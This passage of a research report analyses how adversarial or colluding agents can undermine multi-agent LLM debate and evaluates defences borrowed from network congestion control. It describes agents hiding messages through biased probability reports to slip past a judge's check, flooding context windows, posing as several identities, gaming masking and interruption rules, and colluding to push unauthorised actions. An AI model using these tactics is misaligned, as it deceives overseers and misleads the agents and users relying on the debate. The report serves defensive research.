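The judge can read so little only because a debater writes a lot. These results also assume debaters with unlimited compute, and they measure the judge's reading in bits, whereas a human judge would have to read and understand the disputed claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited compute and whether a third debater would reduce the reading further.

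### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

A debater can pursue another aim without making the verdict wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The judge reaches the right answer but also gets the message that the owners were negligent, which was not the question.

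In a mathematical analysis of the uncertain-judgement version of doubly-efficient debate, a debater hides a message by shifting each of its reported probabilities slightly, in a direction that depends on the message. Each shift is too small to fail the judge's check, but over many rounds the shifts add up and can reveal the message.

Holland and colleagues propose checking the average error over a window of recent rounds as well as each report. A 100-round window cuts the threshold for detecting a constant bias to a tenth of its single-round value, but it gives the judge more work and catches only persistent biases. The problem they describe is separate from how much compute refutation takes, because the opponent may have no false verdict to refute. A debater that biases its reports this way isn't an adversary in this report's sense, but an agent in a many-agent debate could do the same.

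### A failed attempt at training

The theory describes what debaters should do if training finds their best strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training would produce anything like this in prover-estimator debate. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models, including GPT-5 mini, checked the final subclaims.

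The training barely worked. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it still behaved much like the original model. The larger models showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it had the passage in its prompt.

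Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how training changes a model, and say the failure isn't simply a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested only small models in shallow debates. They also trained the estimator to match the checkers' labels, whereas the protocol rewards it for leaving the prover nothing to exploit. Since the models didn't learn to debate properly even without an adversary, the experiment couldn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

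Experiments on simpler forms of two-sided debate have had mixed results. Buhl and colleagues reported in 2025 that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when there was little or no such difference. In most debates among many agents, all the agents see the same question and material.

### Which guarantees survive a vote

In a majority vote, nobody scores exposed flaws, so an adversary keeps its vote even after an honest agent shows exactly where its argument fails. The adversary can also bring up a new argument in the next round, whereas a debater in Irving and colleagues' game loses if it abandons one line of argument for another. Or it can give an answer without any reasoning, which leaves no step to refute. The 15 unanswered claims in the illustration still matter if other agents take silence for agreement.

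The doubly-efficient guarantee could apply to a panel that checked disputed steps instead of voting. The guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent's goals or training, so it covers a deliberate saboteur as well as a debater trying to win. Suppose each agent writes out its full working, every other agent may challenge one step, and a reliable checker rejects the answer if a challenged step is wrong. One honest agent that can find the errors can then defeat every wrong answer, even if all the others are adversaries, whereas a vote would need an honest majority.

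False challenges would use a limited amount of compute. In a panel of five, each answer faces at most four challenges, so the checker examines at most 20 steps. But if the checker wrongly rejects a correct step 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, four false challenges would defeat a correct answer 18.5% of the time. This adaptation is an inference from the two-sided proof, and it assumes that at least one honest agent can do the task. Agents as weak as those in the Llama panel that Nilayam and colleagues tested would often miss the error.

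Such a check would also require little reading, because each challenge names a single step. The same isn't true of a vote in which every agent reads every message and forms an overall opinion.

The prover-estimator guarantee requires an estimator suited to the prover's particular strategy, opposing rewards for the two sides, and an average over many questions. A voting panel of off-the-shelf models has none of these. An honest agent could still give only moderate probabilities to claims it can't check, but an ordinary vote doesn't record those probabilities.

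Adding debaters also weakens the assumption that each side has an opponent with a reason to expose its lies, since several adversaries can support one another. Irving and colleagues considered a version in which a new pair of agents competes at every step and the judge scores each pair. They warned that judging one statement mid-debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

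Panels with a judge model fall between these cases. An exposed flaw can affect the result, as it did when Liu and colleagues' orchestrator rejected the colluders' fabricated sources. But that orchestrator weighed complete reports and had no rule that a single proven flaw defeats an answer, so the proofs about two-sided debate set no limit on how often an adversary could mislead it.

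## How far does the comparison with network bandwidth and denial of service hold?

An agent that crowds out the others with long messages resembles a computer that floods a shared network link. Engineers have designed rules against flooding since the 1980s, and many of these rules protect well-behaved users without needing to identify the badly behaved ones. When the rules are applied to a debate, the context window or the available compute corresponds to the link, each agent to a sender, and each message to a packet (a small block of data sent over a network).

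This mapping is an inference. The main networking papers long predate debate among language models, and no published work on debate appears to develop the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues come close with a theory in which reading and thinking compete for space in one context window. Security researchers have mostly studied other problems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) catalogues 193 main threats, including an agent that hides instructions in wordy, uninformative reasoning that its peers don't read closely. The extra words in that attack hide the instructions, whereas a flood uses up capacity.

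### How routers share a link

When packets reach a router faster than its outgoing link can carry them, they wait in a queue. The simplest rule for sending them on is first come, first served. Nagle (1985), in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, pointed out that this rule gives the most capacity to the host (a computer on the network) that sends the most packets. Each host therefore gains by sending more, but if they all do so, they can bring the network to a halt.

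More memory doesn't fix an overloaded network. Nagle imagined a router with unlimited storage and packets that expire after about 15 seconds. Under constant overload, the queue grows until packets wait almost that long. Those that get through are so close to expiry that the next router discards them, and eventually nothing arrives. A larger context window may not help a debate either, but there the reason is that an adversary can fill it.

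Networks and debates can both become congested without an attacker. Ferreira and colleagues ran debates among three honest agents, each with a thinking budget of 40,960 tokens. By the third round, the prompts had grown to between 100,000 and 112,000 tokens in a context window of 131,072. That left 19,000 to 31,000 tokens for writing, or roughly half to three quarters of the budget.

Nagle's remedy was to keep a separate queue for each host and send one packet from each in turn. A host that sends ten times as many packets only lengthens its own queue, and its best strategy is to keep one packet waiting. Debates with equal turns already work like this, since each agent adds one message per round.

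Equal numbers of packets don't guarantee equal bandwidth. Demers, Keshav and Shenker noted in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989) that under Nagle's rule, a source with long packets gets more of the link than one with short packets. Similarly, if agents in a debate get equal turns with no cap on length, one that writes 900 tokens per turn supplies nine times as much text as one that writes 100.

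Their solution, fair queueing, imitates a router that sends one bit from each source in turn. Sending single bits would be impractical, so the router calculates when each packet would have finished under that scheme and sends whole packets in that order. A packet's finishing number is

F = max(F_prev, R) + P

where P is the packet's length, F_prev is the finishing number of the same source's previous packet, and R is the number of bit-by-bit rounds completed when the packet arrives. Suppose one agent submits ten messages of 100 tokens at the start and another submits a single message of 1,000. The short messages get the numbers 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and the long one gets 1,000. Both agents have had the same amount of service by then, so neither gains by cutting its text into more pieces or by putting it all in one.

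Demers and colleagues also included an option to serve a source sooner if it has been using less than its share. This makes sense in a network, where a person typing commands needs quick responses and a large file transfer can wait. In a sequential debate, the same rule would let the briefest agents speak first. Xu and colleagues found that speaking first can be a considerable advantage, so an adversary might gain this advantage by submitting a short wrong answer.

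### Dividing 1,200 tokens among four agents

Fair queueing is meant to achieve max-min fairness. No user gets more than it requests, and within that limit the smallest allocation is as large as possible. The same rule then applies to the remaining users and the remaining resource, and so on. With a single resource, each user gets the smaller of its request and a common limit.

Suppose four agents share 1,200 tokens of transcript. Three honest agents would use 100, 100 and 250 tokens, and an adversary would use 1,000. An equal split would give each agent 300, but the honest agents need only 450 in total. Max-min fairness gives the remaining 750 to the adversary, which ends up with 62.5% of the transcript. The result is fair by this standard because every other agent gets all the tokens it would use.

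A fixed cap of 300 tokens with no redistribution limits the adversary to 300 of the 750 tokens written, or 40%. To limit the adversary to a quarter of the text, the cap would have to fall to 100 tokens, the length of the shortest message. *The Cost of Consensus* used a fixed cap on peers' rationales to keep the agents' context windows from overflowing.

The fixed cap leaves 450 tokens unused. If the fourth agent were honest and had a long proof to present, the cap would cut it short for no benefit. Redistributing unused tokens makes sense when a large request reflects a real need, but in a debate a large request may show only that an agent is willing to keep writing. Demers and colleagues acknowledge that max-min fairness assumes all users have equal rights to the resource. An organiser who wants a correct answer has no reason to give an adversary equal rights, but often can't tell which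 agent is the adversary.

Networks also use token buckets, which limit a sender's average rate but allow short bursts. A "token" here is a permit to send a unit of data. The bucket fills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and sending uses up permits. In a debate, an agent might start with 600 permits, use one for each token of text, and gain 200 after every round, up to a maximum of 600. Over five rounds it could write up to 1,400 tokens. A cap of 280 tokens per turn would allow the same total, but the bucket lets an agent write up to 600 tokens at once when it has a long argument to make.

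An adversary could use the same allowance for a burst in the opening round. A network link is free again once a burst has passed, but if the program keeps the whole transcript, the burst takes up space in every later prompt. The bucket's maximum therefore matters as much as its refill rate, and both have to fit the context windows of the models that read the transcript.

### When one agent counts as several

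All these rules depend on what counts as one user. Demers and colleagues considered defining a user as the sending computer, the receiving computer, each sender-receiver pair, or each program running on a computer, and found a weakness in every definition. They chose pairs as the best compromise, although a malicious source could still take an unlimited amount of bandwidth by sending packets to many destinations.

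Briscoe (2007) rejected the whole approach in *Flow Rate Fairness*, a deliberately provocative proposal to Internet engineers. Briscoe saw no reason why flows, which are transfers of data between two applications, should have equal rights. If they do, users can get more capacity by opening more flows or keeping them going for longer. Briscoe compared calling this fair to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, without counting how many boxes each person takes.

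Briscoe wanted networks to measure how much each user's traffic congests the network for everyone else. Suppose two users send at 200 and 300 kilobits per second over a link that carries 450. A tenth of the traffic doesn't fit, so in half a second the users are responsible for 10 and 15 kilobits of excess, respectively. In the debate example, the agents would use 1,450 tokens but have only 1,200, and the adversary is responsible for about 172 of the 250 excess tokens, or 69%.

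This measure has the advantage that splitting the same text among several identities doesn't lower the total. But the total is zero whenever the window has room for everyone's messages, even if the adversary's message is false and every other agent believes it.

Nagle noticed in 1985 that a malicious host could pose as many hosts to get a larger share, but set this aside as a security problem. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, gave the tactic its usual name and analysed it formally. The table shows its effect in the 1,200-token example. The three honest agents have the same token demands as before, and the adversary's identities take as many tokens as they can. The fixed cap is 1,200 tokens divided by the number of identities on the panel.

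| Identities held by the adversary | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of turns and votes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Its share of the text, max-min fairness | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Its share of the text, fixed cap | 40% | 60% | 75% |

Under max-min fairness, the first two extra identities give the adversary no more text, because a single greedy agent already gets everything the others leave. Under the fixed cap they give it much more, and with nine identities the cap is no better than max-min fairness. The extra identities also bring votes, which have no counterpart on a network link. With three identities the adversary can force a tie, and with four it wins every vote. Charging for text, as Briscoe's measure would, doesn't prevent this, because even a one-word answer counts as a full vote.

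Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a system can rule out Sybil attacks only under unrealistic conditions. The system can require every identity to solve a computing puzzle within a time limit, but an attacker with nine times the minimum computing power can still pass as nine participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because if three members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

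Each counterfeit identity reduces the number of attackers a system can tolerate. Under Douceur's formula, if a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities and each faulty participant can hold g identities, it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants. For a majority vote, where φ is one half, three identities per faulty participant lower the limit to one sixth. The formula is stricter than necessary here because counterfeit identities also increase the total number of identities. Including them in the total gives a limit of one quarter, the point at which one adversary with three identities ties with three honest agents.

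How much this matters depends on who chooses the panel. A router can't know which of the flows passing through it belong to the same person. Someone who starts all the agents in a debate knows exactly how many there are and can act as the trusted authority. The danger is greater in a debate that accepts agents from outside, where an attacker could rent enough computing power to run nine of them at once. (Even without any deception, several seats may run on one model and share its mistakes.)

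### Asking honest agents to say more

Some denial-of-service attackers send requests that look legitimate and make a server do a lot of work. They obey every protocol, much like a debate adversary that stays within its turns and its token cap. They usually send requests far faster than honest clients, which leave most of their bandwidth unused. *DDoS Defense by Offense* (Walfish, Vutukuru and colleagues, 2006) therefore proposed a defence called speak-up, which asks all clients to send more traffic.

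If honest clients send g requests per second, attackers send B, and the overloaded server drops requests at random, the honest clients get g/(g + B) of the service. If they instead send G requests per second, the most their bandwidth allows, their share rises to G/(G + B). With g at 10 and both B and G at 90, it rises from 10% to 50%.

The extra traffic is dummy data. A front end separate from the server collects it, admits the client that has sent the most, and discards the data. The system doesn't have to identify anyone, because an attacker that poses as a hundred clients still has only its own bandwidth to divide among them.

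Walfish and colleagues tested this with 25 honest and 25 hostile clients that had equal bandwidth. The server needed only 15% more capacity than in the ideal case to answer every honest request. They also proved that if the server handles requests at regular intervals, a client supplying a given share of the incoming data gets at least half that share of the service, however the attackers time their traffic. But the extra traffic can harm bystanders. In a deliberately harsh test, a bystander's very small download on the same narrow link took almost six times as long.

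The most literal counterpart in a debate would be to ask all the agents to write more when one dominates. Honest agents often have unused allowance, as they did in Hu and colleagues' debates. In Ko and colleagues' length experiment, the adversary's longest message probably made up more than half of the peer text. If the four honest peers had each written as much, the adversary's share would have fallen to 20%.

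But most debates have no front end to absorb the extra text, so it goes into the context windows that the defence is meant to protect. In the earlier example with a 2,000-token window, the adversary's 900-token message left the honest agents a little room to reason. If each of the four agents wrote 600 tokens, the total of 2,400 would leave no room, and the defence would do more damage than the attack.

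Even if speak-up worked perfectly, it would only reduce the adversary's share to one proportional to its resources. One adversary among five agents with equal budgets would get a fifth, which equal turns and caps are already meant to give it. When Nilayam and colleagues limited their adversary to the same completion budget as the other agents, it still halved the accuracy of the honest Llama agents.

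A better counterpart would require agents to submit work that their peers don't have to read. For instance, a program could require code that passes a set of tests, and forward only a short message. That work would have to be evidence for the answer itself, because an adversary could solve an unrelated puzzle as easily as an honest agent and then use its place in the debate to make a false claim.

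Speak-up's treatment of difficult requests suggests another approach. Attackers may deliberately send requests that take the server a long time, so the front end divides the work into short slices and makes the client win a new auction for each one. A debate could similarly deduct from each agent's budget the tokens needed to check its claims. In the earlier illustration, refuting a false claim takes 200 tokens. If each claim used that much of its author's budget, 1,000 tokens would cover five claims, as many as the honest agent can refute. However, someone would have to estimate how many tokens each check needs, and an honest agent with a correct but difficult argument would also lose tokens.

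### Where the comparison breaks down

Excess traffic harms a network by its volume, whatever the packets contain, so a router can detect and limit the harm by counting packets. In a debate, a short false message can mislead other agents while using less than its fair share of tokens, so counting tokens would not detect it.

Some harmful messages, such as a request for an action, can fit in one sentence and need hardly any argument. Liu and colleagues had three colluders in a panel of five press for actions that the user hadn't authorised. The group carried out an unauthorised read in 100% of cases and an unauthorised write in 96%, far more often than it accepted the colluders' wrong answers.

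The most straightforward defence against flooding is to add capacity, which is expensive and also less useful against false content. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds from one to three, the attacks had roughly the same effect on answers, actions and token costs. A larger context window can restore honest agents' room to reason, but it doesn't make a false claim less persuasive.

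Nagle's queues were also designed for selfish hosts. A selfish host benefits when its own data arrives, so it has a reason to slow down when extra packets only delay its own traffic. An adversary trying to make a debate fail may succeed even if its messages arrive late, as long as the other agents keep waiting for them. Nagle observed that strict rules work when behaviour is easy to monitor and tend to fail when good behaviour is hard to define. Refusing to change an answer is good behaviour if the answer is right but harmful if it is wrong, and the program running the debate usually has no reliable way to check.

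Discarding a message is also much riskier than discarding a packet. If a router runs out of memory, Nagle's rule drops the last packet in the longest queue. The sender can usually transmit it again, so the loss mainly causes a delay. An argument removed from a debate may not be made again, especially if the agent that made it has lost its turn.

A program that muted every agent that disagreed with the majority would sometimes silence agents that were right. In the earlier example of five honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong on 16.3% of questions, and on nearly all of those at least one agent in the minority has the right answer. In the gem example, B found its mistake by reading A's working. If the program had muted A, then B and C would have had only each other's errors to read.

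## Can limits that treat all agents alike contain an adversary?

The simplest defences apply the same rule to every agent, so the organiser doesn't have to judge which agents are honest. Researchers designed most of these rules to save tokens or to stop honest mistakes from spreading, and have rarely tested them against an adversary.

| Rule | Harm it could reduce | Tests with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
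| Short caps and shortened peer messages | Crowding out | Adversaries have worked under caps, but no known test varies the cap for everyone |
| Fewer readers per message | Crowding out, some persuasion | One small test with a planted false claim |
| Masking doubtful messages | Persuasion | None, only honest mistakes |
| Simultaneous or shuffled turns | Persuasion through a fixed place in the order | None |
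| Interruptions under a shared token budget | Persuasion and stalling | None, only honest agents with wrong answers |
| Voting without discussion | Persuasion, crowding out and stalling | Yes, in votes taken before attacked debates |

### Shorter messages

A short cap mainly prevents crowding out. In the earlier example with 2,000-token windows, limiting the adversary's 900-token message to 320 tokens would raise the honest agents' estimated accuracy from 8% to 62%. The cap has to stay fixed, because a rule that redistributes unused tokens gives them to whichever agent keeps writing.

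A program can also let agents write at length but pass on only part of each message. *The Cost of Consensus* passed on at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so an agent with nine peers received at most 1,260 tokens of reasoning per round, however much the others wrote.

Neither method does much to prevent persuasion, because a wrong answer with a short reason fits under almost any cap. Nilayam and colleagues found considerable harm under an equal cap, but they didn't vary the cap, so a much lower one might have reduced the harm.

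Short caps can also cut off honest agents before they answer. *The Cost of Consensus* first tried a cap of 350 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects such as college physics and formal logic. By the third round of debate, 82.2% of the outputs from Ministral-3-8B had no readable answer because the model reached the cap while still explaining itself, compared with 30.3% when the same agents revised their answers without seeing one another's. Reading peers' messages had made the model write more. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens solved the problem and increased the accuracy of debate from 40.7% to 62.0%. The other two models' outputs mostly fit within the smaller cap, and Llama-3.1-8B scored a few points higher with it.

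An adversary could benefit from this without breaking any rule. In a team of ten, if each of the nine honest agents has an 18% chance of finishing its answer, they cast an average of 1.6 valid votes. An adversary that always gives a short, well-formed answer would then hold more than a third of the valid votes.

No published experiment appears to vary only the adversary's share of a fixed total of turns or tokens. Liu and colleagues come closest by testing one, two and three adversaries in a panel of five, but each extra adversary adds a vote as well as a turn. A direct test could give five agents one vote each and 2,000 public tokens between them, then vary the adversary's allowance from 100 tokens to 1,000. If the harm hardly changed, tighter caps would be of little use against persuasion.

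### Fewer readers per message

Another way to limit an adversary is to reduce the number of agents that read each message. *GroupDebate* (2024) split GPT-3.5 agents at random into small groups, which debated internally for two rounds and then read summaries of the other groups' discussions. This used up to 51.7% fewer tokens than a full debate. Before the groups exchange summaries, an adversary in a group of two can address only one other agent. However, it supplies half the material for its group's summary, which every other group reads.

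In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method. Eight copies of a model answered independently, and in each later round every agent read the responses of two randomly chosen peers. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on five sets of questions was 76.9% after 14 rounds and 77.3% when the debate stopped after three. Stopping early cut average token use from about 57,000 per question to 12,000. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, also did slightly better with three rounds than with 14. GPT-4.1 was an exception on grade-school maths, where stopping early lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 91.3%.

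None of these agents was adversarial, but if one were, each honest agent would have a two in seven chance of reading it in any round after the first. The chance of reading it at least once would be 49% in a three-round debate and 99% in a 14-round one. Random selection therefore protects agents from a single adversary only in short debates.

An agent that does draw the adversary also reads fewer peers that could contradict it. The adversary supplies half of what that agent reads from its peers, instead of a seventh. With three adversaries among the eight agents, an honest agent has a one in seven chance of reading only adversaries in a given round. Ko and colleagues found that accuracy usually began to fall sharply once adversaries were a majority of the peers an agent read. Small samples can produce such majorities by chance. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility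 Scoring* (2025) similarly argues that an adversary might gain control of part of the group in a ring or chain, but does not test this.

The protection against crowding out is much stronger. If each honest agent in the 2,000-token example reads one peer instead of three, even an agent that draws the 900-token message has 890 tokens left for reasoning. Its accuracy would be about 63% under the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, compared with 8% for an agent that reads all three.

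The best direct evidence on persuasion comes from Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They gave a false claim to one of six copies of grok-4.3 and varied the number of peers connected to each agent.

| Peers connected to each agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that adopted the claim directly from its source | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
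| Share of the other five agents that had adopted it by the end | 20% | 33% | 33% |

In every network, a third of the agents that received the claim from its source adopted it, so the number of adopters grew with the number of readers. The last row covers only 12 of the 36 tasks, but it suggests that limiting the number of readers reduced the spread as well as delaying it.

Niu and colleagues also analysed the spread mathematically. In a network where every agent has k connections, each agent spreading a false claim converts an average of

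R = qτk

others at the start. Here τ measures how much exposure each connection provides, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim and passes it on. If R is below 1, the claim tends to die out. Fewer connections lower R, but they also give an agent fewer independent opinions to compare. In one example, agents are right 65% of the time alone and must reach 90% by taking a majority vote with their neighbours, which requires at least 16 neighbours. With τ at 0.12, a network can then meet both requirements only if q is below 0.52.

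The result changes if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers. R then depends only on q and the sender's total, so adding readers doesn't make it easier for an error to start spreading. In ordinary debates, every reader receives the whole message, so adding readers increases exposure. The model also assumes that agents spreading the claim can be corrected, but an adversary would keep repeating it.

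### Showing agents only what is different

*S2-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selected messages by content instead of at random. It removed any answer that matched the receiving agent's own or one that agent had already received, and agents stayed silent when nobody disagreed. With five agents and four rounds, this used up to 94.5% fewer tokens than ordinary debate. Accuracy changed by −2.7 to +3.4 points across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

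The filter lowered accuracy even when all the agents were honest. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths, removing it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.6% but nearly tripled token use. Repeated answers use more tokens, but they also show an agent how many others agree with it.

The same filter could do more harm than good when an adversary is present. Suppose four honest agents agree that the treasure chest holds 595 gems and an adversary claims 560. The program removes the honest answers because they match, so each honest agent reads only the adversary's message. The adversary's disagreement also keeps all four in a debate that would otherwise have ended. The filter could help against colluders, because three adversaries giving the same wrong answer reach each reader as one message. Zeng and colleagues tested none of these cases.

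### Masking doubtful messages

Agents can also check their peers' messages and ignore those that look wrong. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, tested two ways of doing this in debates among three agents. In the first, the model judged whether each message was right, and the program removed those that failed. In the second, the program kept only the message with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the words in a text. Low perplexity can be a sign that the model was confident in its answer.

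Tian and colleagues' theory assumes that an agent that has read N wrong messages answers correctly with probability e^(−αN), where a larger α means that the agent is easier to mislead. If one wrong message leaves an agent right 80% of the time, two leave it right 64% of the time. Removing wrong messages therefore always helps in this theory, and an adversary guarantees that there is at least one to remove. (The formula also implies that an agent with no wrong messages to read is always right, which is unrealistic for hard questions.)

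The results were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B judged messages itself, its score rose 1.2 points on competition maths but fell 2.8 on grade-school maths. The perplexity rule raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 71.2% to 80.2% on competition maths, but a vote among six independent answers scored 82.0% with fewer tokens. Having the model judge messages usually increased debate's token use by 13% to 41%, whereas the perplexity rule reduced it by about 30%.

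Masking was least reliable where agents most needed it. Qwen2.5-7B identified every wrong message on 71.4% of the grade-school problems, 39.6% of the competition problems and only 6.6% of a harder set of general questions. Masking removes only the false arguments an agent can recognise, and the agent may not need protection from those.

Tian and colleagues tested only honest mistakes. An adversary could exploit the perplexity rule by using private compute to write many versions of a wrong answer and submitting the one most predictable to the model. If that version were selected, it would be the only message the other agents read in the next round. The agents in these experiments ran on the same model, so the program could make the selection once for the whole group, and a single wrong selection would affect every agent.

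### Simultaneous and shuffled turns

Simultaneous turns prevent an adversary from influencing the others before they have written anything in that round. Shuffling the turn order stops one agent from speaking first every time, though whoever speaks first still has an advantage. Neither rule needs extra tokens.

The only recent comparison of turn protocols provides little evidence of how well this works. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three different models estimate how world events would affect US inflation. In one version, agents saw what others had written in the same round, and in another they saw only the previous round, which makes their turns effectively simultaneous. The share of turns in which agents referred to one another was 3.8 percentage points higher when they could see the current round, but this difference could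 be due to chance. There was also no clear difference in how far their forecasts converged. Both versions shuffled the speaking order, so the comparison doesn't test shuffling. The study also measured agreement instead of accuracy.

A program could also shuffle the order in which simultaneous messages appear in each reader's prompt, so that no agent always appears last.

*The Cost of Consensus* ordered peers by stated confidence, so an adversary could move up the list by claiming a confidence of 100. This would usually put it in a large tie for first place, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the honest agents' first-round scores were already 100, depending on the model. Stated confidence also correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.02 to 0.17). A false claim could matter more in the final vote, because the program broke ties in favour of the answer with the highest total confidence.

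### Interrupting a wrong argument

An agent that thinks a speaker is wrong usually has to wait for the whole message before it can reply. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) let agents respond after each sentence. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B shared 500 public tokens. The program revealed each message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the other agents chose whether to listen or interrupt and rated their urgency from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter spoke next, and the program discarded the rest of the previous speaker's message. If nobody was speaking and nobody wanted to, the turn passed in silence. When the tokens ran out, the agents voted.

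The debates used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had sometimes answered right and sometimes wrong. Each debate began with a prepared mix of these answers, and the table shows how often the final vote was right.

| Speaking rule | Two agents start wrong | One agent starts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, whole messages | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent agent next, whole messages | 43.7% | 73.8% |
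| Most urgent agent next, with interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% |

Choosing speakers by urgency gave about half of the improvement and interruptions gave the rest. Part of the benefit came from protecting agents that were already right. When one agent started with a wrong answer, the fixed order always had that agent speak first, and the accuracy of the other two fell from 100% to about 60% early in the debate. With interruptions, their accuracy stayed at about 86% or higher.

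The agents that started wrong were honest and could change their minds. By the end of the debates with interruptions, they answered correctly about 40% of the time. An adversary would never help the group by correcting itself, so the gains would probably be smaller against one.

The shared budget limits how much public text a debate can contain, but the rules don't guarantee each agent a fair share of it. Honest agents are instructed to keep their urgency low unless they have a specific reason to speak, so an adversary that claimed an urgency of 9 after every sentence would win most contests for the next turn. It could then keep talking until another agent interrupted.

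The adversary could also use interruptions to remove correct arguments. Suppose an honest agent begins its solution to the gem problem by explaining that there are 140 rubies. If the adversary interrupts before the next sentence, the calculation of the emeralds disappears from the debate. The honest agent then has to win another turn to repeat it, which uses more of the shared budget.

Timing could help the adversary too. In debates where two agents started wrong, interruptions by agents with the right answer were generally more successful in the first 200 tokens. Between 300 and 350 tokens, interruptions by agents with a wrong answer were more likely to change someone's mind. An adversary could therefore save its main argument until the honest agents had few tokens left to reply.

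An adversary could waste the other agents' private compute by using very short sentences, because both listening agents have to reconsider the debate after every sentence. If the sentences are 25 tokens long, a 500-token debate takes 20 turns and the listeners write 40 assessments. With five-token sentences, they write 200.

A program could reduce these risks by allowing each agent only one interruption and letting the interrupted speaker finish later. The limit would still apply to all agents alike, so an honest agent that noticed two separate errors could stop only one of them in time. Kimura and colleagues did not test such a limit.

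### Voting without discussion

If agents never read one another's messages, an adversary can influence the outcome only through its vote. It can't persuade other agents, fill their context windows or prolong the debate, so amplification is zero. Its vote can still do considerable damage in a small panel, as in the earlier example with five agents.

In the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, discussion with an adversary more than halved the accuracy of GPT-3.5's votes on general knowledge. Using the votes taken before the debate would have prevented this loss. With stronger models, voting without discussion often prevents much less harm.

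Voting matched or beat debate in most of Nguyen and colleagues' 980 settings, which suggests that using it as a defence sacrifices little accuracy when every agent is honest. *The Cost of Consensus* adds a more detailed comparison, in which ten copies of a model answered each question over three rounds and then voted. In one version, agents read shortened messages from all nine peers before revising. In another, called isolated self-correction, they saw only their own previous answer. In a third, used as a control, they read solutions to unrelated problems.

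The maths problems were grade-school questions with the numbers replaced by larger, unusual ones. Qwen answered 1,017 of these and the other models answered 100 each. Every model also answered 100 hard multiple-choice questions. The experimenters ran everything three times.

| Model and questions | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated messages | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, self-correction |
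|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

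Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction (the lowest ratio in the table is 2.2). Agents used nearly all the extra tokens for reading. On the maths problems, Qwen also did worse when it read relevant solutions than when it read irrelevant ones.

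Discussion increased agreement but not the number of right answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents gave the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time, the highest rate of the three models. *The Cost of Consensus* describes this as abandoning their own reasoning to follow the majority, but much of the agreement must have existed already, because an average of 87.2% of the agents on a team shared the same answer before any discussion. In a smaller test on the maths problems, agents using the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen matched the majority 95.4% of the time, and debate again scored below self-correction.

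When each Qwen agent read from two peers instead of nine, debate on the multiple-choice questions used less than half as many tokens. The agents matched the majority less often (77.2%, down from 85.5%), but accuracy stayed at 60.7%, which was still lower than with self-correction.

Ministral's results on maths show most clearly how discussion can turn correct answers into wrong ones. An agent that was right before reading its peers became wrong 70% of the time. Across all three runs, self-correction solved 100 problems that debate did not. On 56 of these, a majority of the debating agents had the right answer before reading their peers, so a vote at that point would have been correct.

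None of these teams included an adversary, and the models were small. But an adversary's messages have no effect on agents that never read them, so isolation protects those agents no matter how persuasive the adversary is. Self-correction also lets honest agents use more compute to find their own mistakes.

### What honest agents lose

Isolated agents can't correct one another. On the maths problems in *The Cost of Consensus*, debate was right and self-correction wrong on 3.4% of attempts with Qwen, 5.0% with Llama and 5.7% with Ministral. These figures may overstate the loss from isolation, because two runs of the same method would also differ on some problems.

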